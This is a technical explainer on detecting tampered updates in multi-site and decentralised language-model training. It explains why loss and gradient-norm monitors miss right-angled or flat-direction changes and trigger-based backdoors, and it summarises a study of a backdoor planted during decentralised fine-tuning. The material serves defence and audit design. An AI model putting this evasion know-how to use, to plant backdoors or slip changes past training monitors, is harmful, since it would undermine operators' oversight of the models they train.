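# Detecting tampered updates in multi-site AI training when loss and gradient norms look normal

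## How sites exchange updates and what operators watch

Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers, its parameters, until the model predicts text well. Companies have usually done this inside one data centre, where thousands of chips share very fast connections. Multi-site training spreads the work over several data centres, supercomputers or privately owned computers, which exchange results over longer and slower links, sometimes the public internet. Those results change the model directly, so someone who alters them in transit or sends false ones can change the model without touching the training data or the finished parameters.

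Operators monitor a training run mainly through a few curves, especially the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts) and the gradient norm (the length of the vector that drives each adjustment). Both can look normal while the model changes in unintended ways. The reason depends on what the sites send each other and when in the process each logged number is computed.

### One training step

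A training step begins with a batch of text. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model whose batches each hold 2,048 sequences of 4,096 tokens (word fragments), or about 8.4 million tokens. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over all tokens in the batch, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The computation then runs backwards through the layers to produce the gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly.

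Suppose M sites each process an equal share of the batch. Site m computes its own gradient g_m, and the sites average:

ḡ = (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_M) / M

If one site's gradient is wrong by a vector δ, the average gradient ḡ is wrong by δ/M. The gradient norm ‖ḡ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ḡ. If the norm exceeds a threshold c (usually 1, according to Avraham and colleagues), the software clips the gradient by multiplying ḡ by c/‖ḡ‖. Clipping limits the gradient's length but doesn't change its direction, so it doesn't protect against a wrong gradient of normal length.

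Last, the optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters. The common choice, AdamW, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its squared gradient. It moves the parameter by the first average divided by the square root of the second, times a learning rate, and also shrinks every parameter a little. Because of the division, the gradient norm does not measure how far the model moved. The running averages also mean that an altered gradient keeps some influence well after its own step. In Pluralis-8B, the average of squared gradients has a time constant of 20 steps.

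The loss logged for each step is measured before that step's update is applied. An altered update can therefore affect the logged loss only from the next step on, when the loss is measured on different text.

### What crosses the link

The scheme just described is called data parallelism. Each worker holds the whole model, processes different data, and averages its gradients with the others. Data centres that work this way communicate once every batch, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. The traffic is enormous because a gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek v3 would take 5,000 years using naive data parallelism over consumer connections with upload speeds of 60 megabits per second.

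When sites exchange gradients at every step, they all apply the same averaged gradient to the same parameters, so their copies of the model should stay identical. An auditor can compare the copies, and one that differs is evidence that something went wrong at that site or in transmission to it. This comparison can't detect a false gradient that enters before the averaging, because that gradient changes every copy in the same way.

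Pipeline parallelism divides the model instead of the data. Each worker holds some of the layers and passes its activations (the intermediate values its layers compute) to the next worker. On the way back, it receives the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations, uses it to compute the gradient for its own parameters, and passes an activation gradient to the previous stage. Because of the chain rule, a wrong activation gradient corrupts the parameter gradients of the stage that receives it and of every earlier stage, and no averaging over sites between stages dilutes the error. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, point out that corruption from an early stage may become visible only several stages later, where it can make honest workers look suspect. Defences that rely on averaging parameter gradients across many workers do not apply to activations or activation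 gradients.

Large runs combine the two. Pluralis-8B had seven pipeline stages, each with several workers holding copies of the same layers. A coordinating computer relayed every activation from one stage to the next.

To save bandwidth, a growing family of methods exchanges nothing between copies of the model for many steps at a time. The best known is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each site starts from the shared parameters θ, takes H ordinary steps on its own data, arrives at θ_m, and sends the difference:

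Δ_m = θ − θ_m

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) call this difference an outer gradient in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. The sites average their outer gradients, and a second optimizer applies the average to θ as if it were a gradient. An update here means whatever one site sends another to change the shared model, so it can be the gradient of a single batch or the sum of many local steps.

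*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which each participant computed for 20 minutes, or 30 local steps, before sending one update. An auditor would have to repeat all 30 steps to recompute that update. The participants also compressed their updates more than 146-fold by sending only the 64 largest entries in each block of 4,096, rounded to two bits. Each kept the remainder in a local buffer and added it, slightly reduced, to its next update. A receiver would therefore need the sender's buffer as well as its data to verify an update.

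When sites exchange updates infrequently, an auditor also can't detect tampering just by checking whether their copies of the model match. Pluralis-8B went further than DiLoCo in this respect. Its workers sent out no parameter gradients. Instead, the workers of a stage averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. Honest workers' copies drifted apart between those averages, and Avraham and colleagues found that the disagreement among copies was slightly larger than the distance their average moved between snapshots taken 500 steps apart. Two sites' parameters normally differ in such a run, so only the size or pattern of the difference could be suspicious.

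### How far multi-site training has come

One reason to train across sites is that cloud customers often cannot get a large enough block of chips in one region, as noted in *CrossPipe* (2025), a paper on scheduling pipeline and data parallelism between data centres. DiLoCo-style methods are well suited to multi-site training. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), they tolerate averaging rounds in which only some copies of the model take part, and they become more effective as models grow.

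Several reports of actual runs have come out in 2026. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the announcement that accompanied Google's paper on the method, reports a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary connections between data centres can supply. The announcement's bandwidth comparison, 0.84 gigabits per second against 198 for conventional data parallelism, comes from simulated runs.

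Two other runs accepted outside participants. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by at least 70 different participants, with an average of about 17 contributing to each round. Pluralis-8B ran for 40 days in May and June 2026 on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Public research institutions are at an earlier stage. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes one small model trained across three supercomputers and calls the value of such training operational rather than competitive. The model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 34.7 on held-out text, against 28.2 for a centralised baseline.

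Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that a much larger run, using 10 gigawatts across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, is technically feasible. This is an engineering estimate and doesn't show that anyone is building it. But Google has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across distant regions, and a run open to outsiders has reached 72 billion parameters, so the security of exchanged updates is already a concern.

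### Where an update can be altered

An attacker on the link changes data as it passes between two honest machines. The link includes any storage service that the data passes through. Participants in Covenant-72B, for example, uploaded their updates to cloud storage and downloaded everyone else's from there. The link is the easiest place to defend because the sender still holds the true values. Cryptographic authentication of each message lets the receiver reject a changed one, and comparing the sender's record with the receiver's exposes the change afterwards.

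A compromised machine is a harder case. It belongs to an honest site, but an intruder or altered software controls what it computes, and it signs its false values with a valid key. In Agora, for example, workers prove to each other when they connect that the run's operator admitted them. These credentials identify the workers but don't show whether the values they send are correct. Operators can instead check the computation itself. An auditor can replay a step by recomputing it elsewhere from its saved state and data. In a pipeline, a trusted machine can test the signals between stages. Where several sites do comparable work, a persistent difference over many steps can identify the one at fault. A hardware fault that silently gives wrong results would trigger the same checks. The machines that do the averaging need the most care, because comparisons between sites don't catch a false value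 introduced there. For reliability, Avraham and colleagues used only their own machines in that role.

Replay is weaker against a dishonest participant who controls an entire site, including its data, saved states and logs. If the site may choose its own data, it can compute a correct gradient on text selected to steer the model, and a recomputation from that text will match. The operator therefore has to assign the data and verify that the site used it. In Covenant-72B, a validator did something close to this on a sample of updates. It measured how much each update lowered the loss on the participant's assigned data and on other data, and gave a negative score when the loss fell more on the other data.

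Robust aggregation, which combines updates so that a minority of bad ones has limited influence, and statistical comparisons between sites also belong here. Both depend on an honest majority. Dolatabadi and colleagues, for instance, assume that fewer than half the workers at each pipeline stage are malicious and that honest workers hold the first and last stages. With two sites under different owners, one bad site is half the total, so there is no honest majority to compare it with. Tests of the finished checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) apply to all of these cases because they do not depend on where the alteration happened.

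The accounts of these open runs document no case of someone altering gradient traffic. They describe machines dropping out, failed averaging rounds, and submissions that the operators filtered out as low in quality or suspected of copying. Agora's admission service also turned away some would-be participants for running an outdated or modified version of the software, which doesn't prove that they intended harm. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), which describes the scoring system behind Covenant-72B, lists copying another participant's update and registering twice to submit the same one as forms of cheating. These are ways to collect a reward without doing the work, rather than ways to steer the model. The lack of a known case is weak reassurance because there are few detailed run reports, and an operator who watched only the usual curves might not have noticed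 tampering.

### What the logs contain

Four kinds of measurement make up the usual record of a run. Each compresses a great many values into one or a few.

| Quantity | How it arises | What it averages away |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Mean prediction error over all tokens in the current batch | Rare kinds of text; differences between sites |
| Validation loss | The same mean on a fixed held-out set, at intervals | Any behaviour that the held-out text does not bring out; events between measurements |
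| Gradient norm | Length of the whole gradient, once per step | Direction; which layers or sites the length came from |
| Per-layer statistics | Norm, mean or spread of the values in each layer | Direction within the layer; individual parameters |

If a model's loss rises by a full unit on one token in a million, the average loss over a batch of 8.4 million tokens rises by 0.000001. For comparison, the loss curve that Avraham and colleagues report ends at 2.41. This matters most for a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the validation text never contains the trigger, the validation loss does not reflect the behaviour.

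The gradient norm can hide changes in a similar way, because squared norms add up across parts of the model. If the whole gradient has norm 1.0 and one group of layers contributes 0.1, doubling that group's norm to 0.2 raises the total by only 1.5%. Logging the norm by layer or stage makes this kind of change visible. Avraham and colleagues plotted the norm separately for the first, middle and last stages and found it consistently larger in the last, which a single overall norm would not have shown. When the norm is recorded also matters, because clipping caps it at a threshold, and a log of clipped norms would hide the large values an operator wants to see. Agora records the values before clipping.

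In methods with many local steps, each site reports the loss of its own copy of the model on its own data, and the average of those losses is not the loss of the merged model. When outsiders take part, the reports also come from machines the operator does not control. Agora accepted loss reports only from signed sources entitled to make them, which stops a stranger from forging a report but does not ensure that an admitted machine reports truthfully.

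During the Pluralis-8B run, network trouble made some averaging rounds fail around steps 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000, and the disagreement between copies of a middle stage jumped. Avraham and colleagues report that these jumps had no measurable effect on the training loss, although they also show a brief disturbance in the loss near step 40,000, which they attribute to many contributors leaving at once. The jumps were accidental and the next successful averaging round erased each one, so they do not show that a deliberate, lasting change would also leave the loss unaffected. A direct comparison of saved parameters across workers revealed the jumps, and this measurement is not among the four in the table. The alerts on Agora's training signals covered signs of a run breaking down, such as a diverging loss or exploding gradients.

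## What loss curves and gradient norms can and cannot show

Tampering can change a model without visibly changing its loss or gradient norm curves, for three reasons. The gradient norm measures the gradient's length but not its direction. The loss changes very little when a trained model's weights move in most directions. The text that operators use to measure the loss may never elicit the behaviour that changed. Operators need a different measurement to cover each of these gaps.

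### A new direction with almost the same length

Let g be the gradient that an honest computation would give, and let δ be the vector that an attacker or a fault adds to it. Write r for the relative size of the change, ‖δ‖/‖g‖. If δ is at right angles to g, Pythagoras's theorem gives the new norm:

‖g + δ‖ = √(‖g‖² + ‖δ‖²) = ‖g‖ √(1 + r²)

When r is 0.05, the last factor is about 1.00125, so a right-angled change 5% as long as the gradient raises the norm by about 0.125%. A change of the same size along the gradient would raise it by 5%. The operator sees only the altered norm and cannot tell from the log what it should have been, because the neighboring entries come from different batches of text. A right-angled change raises the norm substantially only when it is comparable in size to the gradient. The increase is 4.4% at r = 0.3 and 41% at r = 1.

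Two unrelated vectors with billions of entries are normally almost at right angles. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For unrelated vectors with n entries, the cosine is typically about 1/√n in size, or roughly 0.00001 for the 8.6 billion parameters of Pluralis-8B. Random noise spread over the whole gradient would therefore raise the norm by almost exactly the amount in the formula.

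Logging the cosine instead of the norm doesn't help much. In the example above, the cosine between the honest gradient and the altered one is 0.99875, an angle of about 3 degrees, and a dashboard that rounds to two decimals would display 1.00. The length of the difference between the two vectors is more sensitive to the alteration. It is 5% of the length of g, which is forty times the change in the norm.

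To compute that difference, an auditor needs a trusted copy of g. An auditor who suspects the link can use the sender's own record, but one who suspects the machine that computed the gradient has to replay the step. The auditor also has to know how much two untampered computations differ because of rounding, since this determines the smallest change the comparison can reveal.

Storing every gradient for later comparison takes a lot of space, since one gradient of Pluralis-8B is about 17 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. An auditor can instead store a sketch, which is the gradient multiplied by a fixed random matrix that shrinks it to perhaps a thousand numbers. The distance between two sketches approximates the distance between the original gradients, and with a thousand numbers the typical error is about 2% of that distance. *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection*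 (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses random projections of this kind to choose training data, working with gradients of around a billion entries. The auditor would still need a trusted recomputation to compare with, but could store the sketches from a whole run on an ordinary disk.

Comparing gradients also leaves out what the optimizer does with them. AdamW divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a change to a gradient that is usually tiny can move the parameter a long way. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) explains that Muon keeps the directions present in the layer's running average of gradients and makes their strengths approximately equal. A component that contributed little to the gradient norm can therefore become a sizeable part of the step.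 For both optimizers, it makes sense to compare the resulting parameter changes as well as the gradients.

### How the loss responds to a small change

Suppose that tampering leaves the parameters at θ + Δ when they should be at θ. If Δ is small, the loss L at the new position is approximately

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

L(θ) is the loss the untampered model would have had. The second term, the slope term gᵀΔ, multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding entry of Δ and adds up the products. It is zero when Δ is at right angles to the gradient. The last term describes curvature using the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter. H shows how the slope changes as the parameters move.

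The slope term connects this expansion with the gradient norm. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, an addition of δ to the gradient moves the parameters by an extra −ηδ. The slope term is then −η gᵀδ, which is zero when δ is at right angles to g. So a change that hardly alters the norm also has almost no first-order effect on the loss for the same batch. An operator who sees two quiet curves shouldn't count them as two independent pieces of evidence. (AdamW breaks the exact cancellation because it rescales each entry.)

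With the slope term gone, curvature decides how much the loss moves. The Hessian has a set of mutually perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and each has a number λ, its eigenvalue, that gives the curvature along it. If Δ extends a distance a_i along direction i, the curvature term is

½ (λ_1 a_1² + λ_2 a_2² + … + λ_n a_n²)

A displacement of length 0.1 along a direction with curvature λ = 100 raises the loss by 0.5, which is easy to see on a curve that ends near 2.41. The same displacement along a direction with λ = 0.001 raises the loss by only 0.000005. Researchers call the first direction sharp and the second flat. The loss barely changes along a low-curvature direction if the slope along it is also small. Where λ is negative, the surface curves downwards, and moving in that direction can lower the loss.

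The expansion holds only close to θ. Both g and H describe the loss on a particular body of text, so a direction that is flat for one kind of text may be steep for another.

### How flat language models are

The Hessian for 8.6 billion parameters would have about 7 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store. Researchers instead estimate how its eigenvalues are distributed, or move the parameters a known distance and measure what happens.

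Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, report that earlier work on smaller networks found a few large Hessian eigenvalues and very many near zero. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, extended the measurement to language models with up to about 120 billion parameters. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, they found a few isolated large eigenvalues, and a thirtyfold increase in the amount of text made no meaningful difference. But these outliers were clear only when the size of a numerical step in the calculation was within a certain range. Outside that range, the distribution looked like that of a random matrix.

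The evidence for the largest model is weaker because Granziol and Juarev ran only ten iterations on 64-token sequences, and they call the resulting plot indicative. It includes very large negative eigenvalues, so the usual assumption that a trained model is at a local minimum of the loss may be wrong for that model and text. They also found that ignoring curvature interactions between layers gave an average relative error of 94% on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. An auditor therefore can't work out how a change affects the loss by examining each layer separately and adding up the results.

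In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the parameters of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in random directions, then tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and the refusal of harmful requests. Scores stayed nearly constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B on the refusal test, they found with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions left the score exactly unchanged at the distance they examined. They also searched for the most damaging direction for a move of the same length. Moving the parameters in that direction made every capability collapse at the smallest distance they plotted.

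Testing random directions therefore reveals little about the effect of a deliberate change, because a model can tolerate a lot of random noise and still be fragile in a particular direction. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on harmful examples and found that its refusals collapsed quickly while its scores in general knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed intact. Averaging the four test results would have understated the drop in refusals.

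These plateaus appear because each answer is scored as either right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used measures based on the probabilities the model assigns, the surface was smooth. They also found that on the plateau, the model's sentences often changed in structure while its final answers stayed correct. A loss curve can therefore show gradual changes that a benchmark score misses. Adding more benchmarks that score answers as right or wrong doesn't necessarily make a monitor more sensitive to small changes.

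Small changes to a trained model's weights can considerably change its task performance. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes work by Gan and Isola, who found that a substantial fraction of small random changes to a large model's weights improve its performance on a given task. The paper explains that each ability can appear within a region around the weights, and that random changes land in wider regions more often. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola reproduced the phenomenon in a small network trained to predict the next value of simple curves. Their results concern task performance, so an operator can't use them to determine how many of those changes would have shown up in the average loss. But given these results, it is unsafe to assume that a small parameter change causes only a small change in behaviour.

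The loss's sensitivity to changes in the weights also varies during a run. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 93 and 170 million parameters and repeatedly measured the loss along one fixed random direction. The loss surface widened as training went on, so moving the weights the same distance raised the loss by less and less. Later in training, the surface was wider in runs with small batches than in runs with large ones. If the same happens in bigger models, an operator who tests a loss alarm by disturbing the model early in a run will overestimate how well the alarm works later.

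In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) report that curvature increased over training in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open family of language models, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' result, partly because the two groups measured different things. Zhou and colleagues followed a random direction and the steepest ones, mostly early in the run, whereas Kalra and colleagues measured how far the model could move along its actual update before the loss rose. Kalra and colleagues also describe an early fall in sharpness before the long increase, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' result. Because curvature depends on the direction and the stage of training, an auditor who reports it should specify both.

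### Why flat directions still matter

Low curvature might suggest that a model has spare capacity, with some parameters whose values make no difference. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) gave some support to this idea. It found that the gradient concentrates in a few high-curvature directions and proposed that learning may happen almost entirely within them.

Later experiments undercut that proposal. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, found that training worked just as well when they left the steep component out of each update. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports the same effect in small image classifiers. The training loss stopped falling when updates were confined to the steep directions and followed its usual course when those directions were removed, although training without them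 often diverged at larger learning rates. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that the steep directions mainly explain how sharpness changes during training and contribute little to lowering the loss.

Many researchers now picture the loss of a language model as a river valley. *Through the River* (2025) describes steep walls on either side of a nearly flat floor, along which the model makes its useful progress. *AMUSE* (2026) traces this picture through a series of recent papers. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) reports that Wen and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of word pairs, that easily predicted tokens correspond to flat directions and uncertain tokens to sharper ones. This picture remains a hypothesis for full-sized models, and the experiments that removed the steep component used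 much smaller networks.

Movement along flat directions isn't suspicious in itself, because honest training depends on it. An alarm that went off whenever an update lay mostly in low-curvature directions would go off throughout a healthy run. An auditor has to check whether the movement matches what the assigned data and the previous parameters should have produced, which again requires a trusted value for comparison.

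### The dispute over flatness

The word "flat" is also used in a debate about how well models perform on new data. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) traces this use to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who argued in 1997 that flat regions correspond to simpler models and should overfit less. In 2017, Keskar and colleagues reported that large-batch training tends to end in sharp regions and small-batch training in flatter ones. That year, Dinh and colleagues objected that one can change a network's sharpness at will without changing any of its predictions.

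Models that compute the same function can have the same loss but different curvature. For example, a model that outputs w₁w₂x and learns from one example, x = 1 with the correct answer 1, has the squared-error loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². When w₁ = w₂ = 1, the loss is zero and the curvature with respect to each parameter is 2. When w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the output is the same for every x and the loss is still zero, but the curvature is 0.02 with respect to w₁ and 200 with respect to w₂. Larger networks have many pairs of layers where scaling one up and the next one down leaves the function unchanged.

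Researchers responded with measures of sharpness that do not change under this kind of rescaling, but these have not settled the debate. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) applied two of them to image classifiers. Common techniques that improve performance on new data often led to sharper solutions, which were frequently also better calibrated and more robust. They conclude that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and advise against using flatness as a general sign of quality.

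Čović and colleagues found that, among runs using the same optimizer, sharper solutions had a larger gap between training and validation accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.69 across 64 runs for each optimizer on a standard image dataset. The relationship did not hold between optimizers. Muon's solutions were less than half as sharp as those of two older optimizers, but the gap was not correspondingly smaller. The correlation also disappeared when the learning rate declined over the run, as it does in most large training runs. Kalra and colleagues likewise describe the evidence on flatness and performance as mixed.

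An auditor doesn't need to take a side, because an audit asks only whether a specific change altered the model. But the objection of Dinh and colleagues still applies to audits. The distance between two sets of parameters doesn't reliably show how much the model's behaviour differs, since a large change can leave behaviour the same and a small one can alter it substantially. Any claim that a change was "in a flat direction" also depends on how the network's parameters represent its function, how far they moved and which text was used to compute the loss.

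If a model's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies in the text, the Hessian of the loss equals the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly those probabilities change as the parameters move. Moving the parameters in a low-curvature direction then hardly changes the model's predictions on that text. No trained model matches the frequencies exactly, but if a change is truly flat on ordinary text, testing on more of the same kind of text won't reveal it. The auditor has to compare the parameters with trusted ones or test the model on a different kind of text.

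Some changes don't affect the average loss because improvements on some tokens cancel deterioration on others. For example, the average stays the same if the loss rises by 0.1 on half the tokens and falls by 0.1 on the other half. An auditor can detect such changes by running the suspect model and a trusted copy on the same text, comparing their predicted probabilities token by token, and averaging the size of the differences so that they don't cancel. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical.

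### Behaviour that ordinary text never tests

Kalra and colleagues also measured how the loss on one kind of data changes as a model trains on another. In their fine-tuning experiments, the model did better on a set of mathematics problems when it moved far enough to leave the region of low loss on its original training text, but better on a broad test of knowledge when it stayed in that region. The measured effect of training therefore depends on the test data. A backdoor is an extreme case, because ordinary text almost never contains its trigger.

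Let p be the share of the measured tokens that follow the trigger. The average loss is then

L = (1 − p) L_ordinary + p L_triggered

When p is zero the second term vanishes, and a longer run of measurements on the same text doesn't bring it back.

Zhou and colleagues validated their models on about 50 million tokens, or about 49,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. If a trigger occurs by chance in one sequence in ten million, a validation set of this size has about a 0.5% chance of containing it. If the set does contain it once, and the average loss on that sequence rises by 1, the validation loss rises by 0.00002.

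Validation loss might look normal even if the validation set contains the trigger, because loss measures how well the model predicts existing text, not how it responds to requests. A model could predict the next word of encyclopedia articles as well as before and yet stop refusing a request that it used to refuse.

Auditors also can't rely on inspecting the training data to detect tampered updates. When someone plants a backdoor through the training data, the examples that teach it remain in the dataset, where an auditor can look for them. Someone who alters an update directly doesn't have to leave any such examples. The data may be clean, the reported batch loss accurate and the validation set well chosen, and the trigger would still not appear in any of them.

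Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that a malicious participant could add a backdoor to a 1-billion-parameter model during fine-tuning with little effect on validation loss. A normal validation loss curve therefore doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor. The experiment used only one model and one collection of finance conversations, and the plotted curves were smoothed, which could hide brief differences. It tested no dedicated defence, so it doesn't show that tampering would get past an operator who checked signals between stages or recomputed part of the work. It also doesn't show that the attack would succeed during months of pre-training on a much larger model.

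Auditors can address this gap by testing the model's behaviour on inputs chosen to elicit the behaviour in question, such as requests it ought to refuse, with many variations in wording and context. They need a clean model for comparison. In Ersoy and colleagues' untampered run, the model answered about 20% of the unsafe prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, which an auditor without that baseline could have mistaken for a sign of tampering. A good result covers only the inputs the auditor tried. A behavioural test may miss an unknown trigger as easily as a validation set does, so checks on the updates themselves are still necessary.

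### What the curves do catch

Loss curves and gradient norms are good at detecting changes that are large, abrupt or disruptive to training. Monitoring them takes almost no extra compute, since the software already computes both, and it rules out a wide range of crude interference.

An earlier attack on pipeline training corrupted the signals between stages and damaged the whole model. Ersoy and colleagues note that an operator could easily detect it from the model's performance or the loss. The expansion of the loss explains why. To first order, an honest step against the gradient lowers the loss by η‖g‖². If a fault reverses the sign of the gradient, the norm stays the same but the step raises the loss by that amount, so a few such steps in a row would turn the loss curve upwards. A fault can also show up in the norm but not the loss. When a single gradient is enormous and clipping limits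 its effect on the model, the norm before clipping jumps but the loss may hardly change.

Disruptions also occur when steps are too large for the curvature. In plain gradient descent, the loss rises once the learning rate exceeds about 2/λ, where λ is the curvature in the steepest direction. Zhou and colleagues caused such disruptions in untampered runs by raising the learning rate to its full value within 16 steps. Spikes and plateaus appeared around the end of that period at every setting, and the spikes were higher at higher learning rates. A spike therefore warrants a closer look but doesn't by itself indicate an attacker. The threshold also depends on the optimizer. Čović and colleagues found that Muon stayed stable in a small network beyond the limit that applies to AdamW's family of methods.

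The mathematics in Zhou and colleagues' paper also shows how further training affects a disturbance to the parameters. In plain gradient descent without noise, each step multiplies a displacement along a direction with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. If ηλ is 0.5, the displacement halves with each step and falls to about a thousandth of its original size after ten steps. If ηλ is 0.0001, about 90% of it remains after a thousand steps. A disturbance along a steep direction shows up in the loss, and further training removes it as long as the step size stays below the stability limit. Training does little to remove a disturbance along a flat direction, which also barely changes the loss. Several such disturbances can add up, and faulty hardware can cause the same kind of lasting drift as an attacker.

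A loss curve that returns to normal after a spike can also mislead. Kalra and colleagues describe how a run that exceeds the stability limit can leave its current region of parameter space and settle in a flatter one. The loss recovers, but the parameters do not return to their earlier values. An unexplained spike is therefore a reason to compare the checkpoint with a replay from before the spike, even if the loss has resumed its earlier course.

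Operators can also record curvature alongside loss and gradient norms. The method of Kalra and colleagues is practical during a large run because it needs only five or six extra evaluations of the loss. *HessFormer* (2025) notes that jumps in the largest eigenvalues often come before the gradient explodes, so measuring curvature could give early warning of instability. But the measurement mainly covers steep directions and the direction of the current update, so a normal reading is only weak evidence that nothing has changed in other directions.

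Smoothing and adaptive alarms can hide changes in the curves. A moving average over 100 steps shrinks a one-step jump to a hundredth of its height, and an alarm that compares each value with the recent average can miss a slow rise because the average rises too. Keeping the unsmoothed values preserves brief events, which these curves show best. A gradual change is easier to see against a fixed reference, such as the loss of an earlier run with the same data and settings, but this comparison cannot reveal a change that does not affect the loss.

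## Separating tampering from hardware faults and ordinary instability

Loss and gradient norm fluctuate constantly in honest runs because the text differs from batch to batch, operators change settings on a schedule, and machines fail or make calculation errors. Operators need to know how large these ordinary fluctuations are to judge whether a change is suspicious. Otherwise, small acts of tampering pass as noise, or the monitor raises so many alarms that staff stop investigating them.

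### Building a baseline of honest variation

The smallest differences that arise without tampering come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and in a large run the order depends partly on the network. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, ran the same training configuration over five network layouts at ByteDance, none of them faulty, and the loss differed by up to roughly 0.01 within 100 steps. They also found that moving a job from 64 to 128 graphics processors (GPUs) changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did, so a small-scale rerun is a poor reference for a large run.

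Operators can remove most of this noise by making the software deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same bits. In ByteDance's production system, this changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. With deterministic software, a repeated step should match the original exactly, so even one differing bit is worth investigating. Sites with different chips usually can't match each other bit for bit, so they have to set a baseline by repeating some steps without tampering and recording how much the results differ.

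Batch noise is usually larger. If the loss on individual sequences has a standard deviation of s, the average over B independent sequences has a standard deviation of s/√B. With s = 0.5 and B = 2,048, that is about 0.011, so neighbouring points on the loss curve would routinely differ by more than 0.01 even if the model didn't change.

An operator can see how this noise affects a whole run by training a small model several times. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports such a test on a 60-million-parameter model. Evaluation loss was 4.30 ± 0.006 after 1,000 steps, across ten random seeds, and 3.50 ± 0.002 after 10,000 steps, across twelve. A gap of 0.01 would therefore be unremarkable after 1,000 steps but about five times the usual spread after 10,000.

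The baseline must also measure the same quantity as the alarm. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated clean runs of two models with 124 and 135 million parameters. Final losses differed by less than 0.0005, but the gap at individual steps reached 0.003 for one model and 0.009 for the other. A limit based on final losses would therefore be 8 to 20 times too tight for single steps.

Learning-rate changes alter what counts as normal. Runs usually begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises to its full value, and Zhou and colleagues' clean runs spiked around the end of a very short warm-up. Xia and colleagues used 154 saved checkpoints of Pythia-1B, an open model, to check how long one calibration stays valid. The best setting for their gradient protection changed often during warm-up, then stayed usable from step 4,000 to step 78,000 and needed only one revision after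 that. This suggests keeping a separate baseline for each phase of the learning-rate schedule. A monitor of update size should also divide the size by the learning rate. AdamW's steps shrink in proportion to the rate, so a fixed limit becomes less sensitive as the rate falls.

Changing the training data can shift the loss abruptly, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. If the operator planned the change, the shift should appear at the scheduled step at every site that received the new data. The order of the data can also change a model's answers. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model twice on healthy hardware, changing only the seed that shuffled the examples. The two models disagreed on 6.7% of the answers in one reading test and 57% of those in a mathematics test, although their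 accuracy differed by less than two percentage points on both. An auditor who treated changed answers as a sign of tampering would therefore have flagged an honest run.

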